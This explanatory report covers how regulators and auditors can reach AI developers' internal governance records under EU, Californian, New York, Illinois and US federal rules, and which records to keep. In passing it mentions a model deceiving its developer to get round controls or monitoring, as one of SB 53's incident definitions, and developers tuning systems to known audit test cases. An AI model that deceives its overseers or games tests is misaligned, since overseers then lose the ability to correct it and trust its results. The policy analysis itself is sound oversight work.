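# Giving regulators and outside auditors access to the internal records of AI developers and users

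## Governance records, auditors and the kinds of access

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep internal records of how they test those systems, approve them for release and deal with their failures. These organisations range from frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models, to hospitals that buy diagnostic models. Most of the records stay private, but regulators and independent auditors want to read them to judge for themselves whether a system works and how much harm it could do.

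A governance record is any internal document or log that shows how an organisation tests, approves, monitors or corrects an AI system, and who decided what. A release approval, for example, may be only an email thread in which a manager agrees that a model can go out, but an outsider can learn from it who agreed, when, and whether anybody objected. An incident log has a dated entry for each failure, recording how staff interpreted it and what they changed. A properly kept file of test results includes the questions, scoring rules and raw outputs as well as the scores, which mean little without them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of material that a company might open to auditors, from board minutes and organisation charts to casual conversations with staff. Much of the value of these records comes from comparing them. For example,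 an auditor needs both the approval and the test results to see that a release was approved before the date of the tests it relied on.

### Reliability and risk

Reliability is how often a system does what it should in its intended use. NIST, the US standards agency, follows an international standard in defining it more fully as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The conditions matter because a model that reads 98 out of 100 X-rays correctly at the hospital that supplied its training data may make more errors at a hospital with older scanners.

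Risk is how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest measure multiplies the two, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths both come to 0.001 expected deaths. Few people would treat those prospects alike, which is a good reason to state likelihood and severity separately.

A system can be reliable and still risky. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. The programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both performed as specified, but the designers had failed to account for how they would interact. Someone checking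 the test file for either part would have found nothing wrong.

The risk from an AI model can also rise as its behaviour improves. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model as of April 2026. Anthropic judged it the best-aligned model it had released, meaning roughly that its conduct best matched what its developers intended, but rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company separately estimates how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the safeguards. Better conduct lowers the first likelihood, while greater skill and more freedom to act alone can raise the second. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison with a seasoned mountain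 guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would. Alignment is different from reliability (Anthropic also called the model "not fully reliable" on long tasks), but a good record on either does not establish how much harm is possible.

### Regulators, auditors and evaluators

A regulator is a public body with legal power over the organisation, which may include power to demand records. A third-party auditor is an organisation that is independent of the developer and checks the developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. New York City's law on automated hiring tools involves both. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that an independent auditor must test such a tool for bias before its first use and every year after that, and that a city department enforces the rule with penalties of up to $1,500 per instance.

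Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing of frontier developers to private bodies under public supervision, much as in financial auditing, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep pace with the technology. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in this proposal.

An organisation can also audit itself. Internal auditors know the systems and have easy access to the files, but they work for the people they are judging. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the organisation hires under contract, from "third-party" auditors, whom it has not hired, such as journalists, nonprofits or a regulator's own staff. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, for any independent outsider, whoever pays.

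An evaluator is an outside body that tests or assesses a system or a company, with or without a formal standard to check against. People easily confuse evaluators with auditors, and METR, a nonprofit and one of the leading evaluators of frontier models, has had to correct them. It had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR said it had not meant to claim that this work was an audit. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally committed to letting those findings affect the release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, because it could not fine-tune GPT-4 (adjust the model with further training) and never had the final version.

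METR's work has since come closer to auditing. METR (2026) reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report, the company's own assessment of its models' risks and the safeguards against them. Anthropic supplied non-public material for the review, and METR published its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and they count an earlier METR review of this kind among the first audits to reach the lowest level. METR describes its own work as evaluations, incident investigations and other published assessments.

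### Four kinds of access

How much these outsiders can find out depends on what the organisation lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. A tool that screens job applications can illustrate all four.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. An auditor of the screening tool might submit thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. Cen and Alur think every auditor should have at least this much access. The evidence comes from the system itself, the developer reveals no secrets, and the same test works on a rival's product or next year's version. But the auditor sees only the behavior that the chosen inputs bring out, and no finite number of queries can show that a failure will never occur. A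 developer who knows the test cases in advance can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. Suppose the tool rejects both CVs in a pair. A black-box test would count the pair as a pass because the verdicts match. An auditor with grey-box access might see that the model gave "reject" a probability of 55% under one name and 95% under the other, a difference that the verdicts don't show.

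White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a particular input). An auditor could take the activations for each CV and check whether a simple statistical classifier can predict the applicant's sex from them. Casper and colleagues describe this check for a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If the classifier cannot tell conservative from liberal users, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than many sample conversations that contain none. They also want auditors to be able to fine-tune the model, since a little extra training can bring back harmful abilities the developer tried to remove. They concede that the methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

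Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, data and internal test results that show how people built, tested and used the system. It includes governance records. The auditor of the screening tool might find an internal report showing that staff had measured the gap between names six months before launch, and an email in which a manager decided to go ahead anyway. Neither querying the tool nor inspecting its weights would reveal these records. This kind of access is separate from white-box access rather than a further step beyond it, since an auditor can have the complete model without any record of how its makers tested it.

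The two papers disagree less than the title of the second might suggest. Casper and colleagues criticize reliance on black-box testing alone. They quote Google's claim, made while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Cen and Alur doubt that auditors usually need access to the whole development process, because an audit that has to work across many systems cannot be tailored to the details of each. Yet they accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, which governance records are meant to show. The remaining disagreement is over how much access a given audit needs, and several authors have proposed graded levels. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators of frontier models still had only black-box access in December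 2025, though a few government institutes had tried out greater access.

### Why published reports do not suffice

Developers often publish a system card with a new frontier model, describing its properties and risks, and some also release risk reports. Brundage and colleagues found this reporting sparse and inconsistent. Companies often left out their methods and sometimes did not name the outside evaluators they had used.

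Fuller publication would help only up to a point, because some information should be withheld. A detailed account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would be useful to anyone trying to make one. Anthropic said it redacted text from its April 2026 report that would make misuse easier, or that would expose commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Ordinary readers cannot check whether such redactions are justified, but the company promised to show the full text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

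Other details are useful only if an expert interprets them. A high score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge may mean that the model is dangerous, or that the questions had leaked into its training data. To tell which, an expert has to examine both the questions and the training data.

A developer that assesses its own model also has a financial interest in the result, because it earns money from releasing the model, usually in a race with competitors. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify themselves. Assessments can go wrong even if nobody lies, since close-knit teams are good at talking themselves out of their doubts. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Government institutes in Britain and the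 United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This evidence only indirectly supports giving outsiders access to internal records.

### Objections to outside access

Audits cost more when they are meant to give more confidence, and if auditing is voluntary, only careful companies will pay for it. Auditors are also short of money and expertise, and too many documents can overwhelm them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

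Companies' strongest objection to giving access is the risk of leaks, since a stolen model could harm the public as well as its owner. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that lets them analyse the model without copying it. They add that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to recruit them. Evaluators have also developed their own precautions. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only the researchers directly involved discuss an unreleased model, under a code name. Such measures do a lot to protect model weights but less to protect documents, because someone who has read a strategy memo still knows what it says.

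When an audit is slow, a developer that waits for it may fall weeks behind its competitors, and one that carries on may have changed the system by the time the auditors report. Brundage and colleagues accept that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

False reassurance is the more serious worry, because a weak audit that people trust may do more harm than no audit. The public thinks a clean financial audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise something much more modest, a mismatch accountants call the "expectations gap". Financial auditing at least has settled standards. As of September 2026, Krywko reported, there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, even as Anthropic's chief executive was proposing to place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. That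 plan let the company redact sensitive or proprietary material, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Chiodo thought that reserving any right to redact exposed the plan's weakness from the start, and the lawyer Lilian Edwards expected commercial and political motives to decide what got cut.

The confusion over METR's early work shows how readily people mistake a limited pilot for oversight. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Readers can then give less weight to an audit that found no problems if it relied on black-box queries to an unfinished version of the model.

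## What the law entitles regulators to see, and what companies have promised

Outsiders can read a company's internal records if the law requires the company to hand them over or the company agrees to. A regulator with a legal power can fine a company for refusing, but people who relied on a promise can usually do little except complain if the company changes its mind. As of December 2026, the European Union has the widest legal powers over AI records, though it has postponed many of them. California requires frontier developers to submit certain reports but gives officials few ways to ask for more. The US federal government relies mostly on companies' promises.

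### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include standalone tools for sensitive decisions, such as software that screens job applicants, and AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name. The deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work, has fewer. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) rewrote parts of the Act and delayed others. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how the Act now reads.

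Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must write technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies. It must also run a quality management system, with written procedures for testing, handling data, reporting incidents and keeping records, and an account of which managers and staff are responsible. A provider that decides its tool is harmless enough to fall outside the high-risk category must still document that assessment, and authorities can ask for it.

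The technical and quality documents must stay available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, which can be as short as six months. An authority investigating a job applicant's complaint after two years could therefore find a complete technical file but no record of how the system scored that applicant.

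Article 21 lets an authority demand all the information necessary to demonstrate that a system meets the Act's requirements, along with access to the logs. The authority must give reasons, but it need not suspect a breach. The word "demonstrate" weakens this power, because a provider asked to demonstrate conformity will send the final test report but may leave out an email in which an engineer objected to the release.

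Article 74 is broader. It gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale are safe and legal, "full access" to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system. This access is limited to what their tasks require and, where appropriate, can be remote, through a technical interface.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must show that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The lawmakers seem to have partly accepted Google's argument against relying on source code. Article 74 does not mention a model's weights, so an authority that wanted them might first have to argue whether they count as documentation, code or neither.

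Providers must also report serious incidents without waiting for a request. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps preserve evidence that engineers might otherwise destroy by fixing the fault right away.

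A provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The terms are more lenient for smaller firms.

Almost none of this binds anyone yet. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so European Union lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone tools and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The general parts of the Act, including Article 74, have applied since August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. National authorities therefore have a right of full access to documentation that no provider has to write yet.

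Many existing systems will remain exempt even after those dates. A system already on the market has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to write the technical file. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

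In the meantime, authorities can investigate practices that the Act bans. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have covered AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Authorities can use their general powers under EU product law, including the powers to demand documents and inspect premises.

The Act gives independent auditors much less access. Among the standalone high-risk tools, only biometric systems may need an outside body to assess them before sale, so the maker of a hiring tool checks its own compliance. An academic or a nonprofit can complain to an authority but has no right under the Act to see a provider's records. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can get documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider for them if necessary.

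### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The National Law Review notes that the delay does not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with an extra year for models already on the market when the duties began. Every provider must keep technical documentation, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers.

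Under Article 91 the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. This probably covers a release approval or the minutes of a safety committee, provided the Commission can explain why it needs them. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

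Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents were not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. These conditions are looser than those for a national authority that wants the code of a hiring tool. The Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that withholds documents or access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and the Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn.

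The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office powers over AI systems, in addition to its powers over models. With some exceptions, it alone now oversees systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. It can ask for information about these systems by "simple request", which the company may ignore, though any answer it gives must be accurate. It can also require the information by formal decision.

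The Office can also conduct inspections, during which its officials may enter business premises, examine and copy books and data in any medium, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms or records. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot demand to see the Office's case file. The Office can order a company to retain documents, and it can appoint outside auditors to help it. These powers come closer than any others in the Act to giving regulators access to the informal records that a company would never put in a technical file.

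The penalties are large enough to matter to a frontier developer. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million for defying an order and up to €100 million for a misleading answer. The Office can also charge a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million, until the company cooperates.

These powers still have gaps. The Office can enter premises under its authority over AI systems, but Articles 91 and 92 give it no similar power for models. Officials inspecting a chatbot would probably come across records about the underlying model, and they can use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act. It is unclear whether they could inspect a chatbot mainly to police its model. The premises must also be in the EU, and most frontier developers are headquartered in the United States. The Act exempts research, testing and development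 before a model or system reaches the market, so the Office may struggle to get records about a model that a company has never released.

A national authority may also be unable to finish an investigation because another company holds the records it needs. For example, an authority investigating a hiring tool may need information about another company's general-purpose model, on which the tool runs. If the authority has made every appropriate effort and still cannot get that information, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever the Office considers relevant. All these authorities must keep what they obtain confidential.

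If a company under investigation offers commitments, the AI Office can also make them binding. A company that then breaks one can face the same fines as for breaking the Act.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The duties on general-purpose models are brief and abstract. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how a provider can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

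The Code's main addition on access to records is that signatories with systemic-risk models send documents to the AI Office without waiting for a request. They send an unredacted copy of their safety framework, which sets out how they assess and manage risk, within five business days of adopting it. They also submit a report on each new model, normally by the time it goes on the market, with the results of their risk assessment and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. They must keep the supporting records for ten years. The Act requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets fixed deadlines for this, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

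The Code also requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators test a systemic-risk model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could apply often, because there are few qualified evaluators.

In the 2026 amendments, European Union lawmakers described codes of this kind as having "limited legal effect" and noted that following one does not create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law. They also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act. A signatory can still rely on the Code to show compliance, as long as the Commission has assessed it as adequate. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties and must find another way to show that it meets them. A signatory that stopped sending its model reports would break a promise,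 but the Commission could not fine it for that alone. The Commission could, however, demand the same material under Article 91 and fine the company for refusing.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, uses its title to describe the law's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and the government checks their claims. The hope is to learn enough about the risks to write better laws later.

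Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This partly covers the unreleased models that the EU's Act may miss. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

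The rest of the law mostly covers what developers must publish. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. It can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

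The state receives a summary of each internal-use assessment but not the assessment itself. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand the test results behind a summary, or the emails in which staff argued about it. It also does not require an independent audit, although a developer must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators. The attorney general can investigate and seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that penalty is about an hour's revenue. The law relies much more on trust than on verification, and Ziosi and co-authors want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

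SB 53 gives some legal force to companies' own promises. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its published framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. If a company commits in its framework to giving outside evaluators access to certain records, California can enforce that commitment. But the company can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the commitments are enforceable, a cautious legal department may well decide it is safer to promise less.

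The duty to report incidents had an early test in July 2026, with what the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes as "the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident reportedly fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. The law's definitions suggest why. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

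- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

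"Catastrophic" here means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A break-in at another company that injures nobody and does less damage than that does not qualify, unless the model also deceived its developer as described in the last item. An expert can learn a great deal from an intrusion about what a model can do and how well its developer controls it, but the definition depends mainly on how much damage the intrusion did. Under the EU's Code, the same break-in might well count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory would have to report within five days. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

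New York's RAISE Act is similar. The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The amended act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

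### State laws on audits

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires developers to give an independent auditor access. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised lawmakers on the bill's wording. The group says the act also sets rules on the auditor's access, how long companies must keep the results and what they must publish. As in California, developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. An annual audit with a right of access would improve on summaries because someone outside the company could compare the framework with what staff actually did.

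How much the audits achieve will depend on the standard they use, and auditors still lack an agreed one. The best-known American framework for managing AI risk, NIST's, is voluntary. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two further measures that California enacted in 2026 to address this. SB 813 has a state agency bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for auditing bodies. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only tells a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027.

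These measures will mostly affect who may call themselves an auditor. That is worth settling because people easily confuse auditors with evaluators, but it will not make the work easier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that designing evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to remains very hard. Registered auditors also gain no right to see a company's files unless another law, like the one in Illinois, requires the company to open them.

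The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of advanced AI take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They would have to hand over items such as code, training data and model weights on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill, which is among the strictest American proposals and goes much further than SB 53.

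### Federal requests and company pledges

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on security threats from AI. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order states that it creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement.

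The administration had disagreed about how far to go. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report of three camps: one favoured innovation, one wanted tighter restrictions on models that foreign adversaries might turn into weapons, and one wanted companies to voluntarily offer the government a first look. The final order largely follows the third camp. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the order as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly.

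A company that cooperates fully with model testing may still reveal little about how it governs itself, because testing does not give testers access to its governance records.

In September the White House turned to the companies' internal arrangements. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord's six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, handles the government's side. In October, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

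The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies and the task force agreed on the dates at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the same six companies.

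All of this is voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that misses the deadline will have broken no law, though one that lied to its customers about having had an audit might face an ordinary deception claim.

The auditor pledge is also vague. As Stan points out, it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its word by signing a contract on December 31. The listed commitments do not specify which records the auditor may read, whether the auditor can speak to staff alone, or who will see the findings. The timing is also awkward, because the companies have until the end of January to adopt their minimum standards, a month after they hire the auditors who might check them against those standards. The companies will apparently write the standards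 themselves.

Still, the pledge has some value. If the companies keep it, all six will have an outside auditor under contract by the new year, which no American law in force requires of all of them. A contracted auditor can ask for access and refuse to sign off without it, and people would notice if the auditor resigned.

The table lists these powers and promises as they stood in December 2026.

| Source of access | Who gets access | From whom | What they get, and when | Penalty | Legal status |
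|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 18–21, 73, 74) | National authorities | Providers; deployers for some logs | Documents and logs on reasoned request; data sets as far as tasks require; source code as a last resort; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Duty, but postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, AI Office powers over systems (Article 75a) | AI Office and auditors it appoints | Companies that build systems on their own models; AI in the largest platforms | Information by request or decision; inspection of premises in the EU; orders to retain documents | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, plus daily penalties | Duty, in force for the parts of the Act that already apply |
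| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Articles 91, 92) | European Commission and experts it appoints | Model providers | Documents on request; access to the model if documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risk | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Duty, in force |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office; external evaluators | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Unredacted framework, model reports and incident reports, without a request | None of its own, but the Act's fines stand behind it | Promise that helps to show compliance with a duty |
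| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers, mostly large ones | Summaries of internal-use risk about every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | Duty, in force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | State oversight office | Large frontier developers | Incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Duty from January 2027 |
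| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Frontier developers | Access for an annual audit | Not covered here | Duty, enacted in 2026 |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal government | Developers of the most powerful models | Models for testing up to 30 days before release | None | Request |
| White House accord | External auditor that the company hires | Six signatories | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing and no stated access to records | None | Promise |

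## Which records to keep and how to show they are complete and unaltered

A right to see records is of little use if nobody kept them, or if an outsider cannot tell whether anyone has changed them. The law leaves much of this open. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. Organisations therefore have to work out for themselves what to keep and how to prove that the records are complete.

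### What belongs in the file

With the ten kinds of record below, an outsider could reconstruct most of a system's history without relying on anybody's memory.

| Record | What it should contain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| System description and version history | Purpose and excluded uses; the model, settings and safeguards in each version, with dates | What was running on a given day? |
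| Data documentation | Sources, licences and filtering of each data set, with version numbers | What did the system learn from, and does that resemble the people it now serves? |
| Test plans and raw results | The pass mark, fixed in advance; questions, outputs and scoring rules; failed runs as well as successful ones | Did the system meet the standard that staff had set? |
| Risk register | Each risk with its rating, owner, safeguards and last review | Which harms did staff expect, and who had to deal with them? |
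| Safety case | The argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with links to the evidence | Why did the organisation think the risk acceptable? |
| Release decisions | Who approved what, for which users and on what evidence; objections; waivers with reasons, conditions and expiry dates | Who accepted the known faults, and on what terms? |
| Incident log | Each failure, when staff noticed it, who handled it and what they concluded | What went wrong, and how quickly did anyone react? |
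| Monitoring logs | Usage, alarms, regular performance checks, and any gaps in the logging | How has the system behaved since its release? |
| Records of internal use | Which unreleased models staff use, for which tasks, and how much of the work a person reviews | What risks does the organisation run before any release? |
| Corrective actions | The change, its owner and deadline, the retest and the new approval | Did the fix work? |

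Engineers' tools already record much of the technical history, such as which code and data went into a training run. But they often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The paper proposes recording human decisions in the same log as technical events. These decisions include approvals, waivers (permission to proceed without meeting a normal requirement) and attestations (signed statements of fact, for example that a licence permits the use of a data set). An organisation that builds on another company's model cannot document the training data, but it can record the exact version it obtained, on what terms, and which of the supplier's documents it relied on.

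In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) pair each kind of evidence with a test that an auditor could run. To test a company's safety framework, the auditor looks for an occasion when it stopped or changed a release. The auditor uses the risk committee's minutes to check whether any release went ahead despite an unresolved safety objection. The auditor also confirms that the model in use is the one that was tested for safety. If the framework has never changed a decision, an auditor should ask why, though the reason may only be that nothing dangerous has come up.

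Public bodies might need only a shorter file. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system behind an official action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. It also proposes a separate test to identify updates so large that they amount to changing the rule the system applies. For those updates, the agency would have to follow the legal process for changing a rule.

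### Records made at the time and later summaries

People produce some of these records as they work, such as saved test output and meeting minutes. Others, such as a system card or a briefing for the auditor, are summaries written afterwards. The difference matters because the writer of a summary already knows how things turned out. If a medical model has since failed on surgical patients, the summary may describe this as a known and managed risk. The minutes from before the release would show whether anybody had mentioned the risk.

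Interviews cannot fully replace records made while the work was being done. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, interviewed staff about two AI projects and found that both teams had lost members. One system had passed through three teams. A person who had stayed said it felt "a little messy" to answer questions about work from so long ago.

Auditors need the summary too. Raw records are full of abbreviations and disputes that no longer matter, and Chiodo's warning about giving an auditor a million documents applies especially to them. A good summary explains how the records fit together and commits the organisation to one version of events. The auditor can then look for records that would disprove a statement such as "we fixed every serious fault before release". The summary should give its author's name and its date, so that nobody mistakes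 it for a record made at the time.

The statement also has to be precise enough to check. Zhao wants the organisation and the auditor to agree on four things before opening the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period the statement covers, the records that would decide it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check. "A person approves every external email" is more specific but still gives no period, policy or record. With a precise statement, the auditor can conclude that the records support it, contradict it or are insufficient to decide it. If they are insufficient, the auditor identifies the missing record.

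### A worked example: a hospital's warning model

Suppose a hospital uses a model that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's rules require a new version to catch at least 85% of past sepsis cases in every group of wards. A version that falls short can go live only if the clinical safety director has signed a waiver beforehand. The file on version 4.2 contains these entries.

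| Record | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Test T-118 | 3 March | Version 4.2 catches 176 of 200 past cases (88%), but only 36 of 50 on surgical wards (72%). Fail. |
| Waiver W-31 | 5 March | The director accepts the surgical result for 60 days, because version 4.2 raises far fewer false alarms than 4.1. Condition: surgical nurses check every patient by hand every four hours. |
| Approval A-77 | 6 March | The release committee approves version 4.2 for all wards, citing T-118 and W-31. A data scientist votes against, preferring to leave the surgical wards on 4.1. |
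| Deployment D-52 | 9 March | Version 4.2 goes live. |
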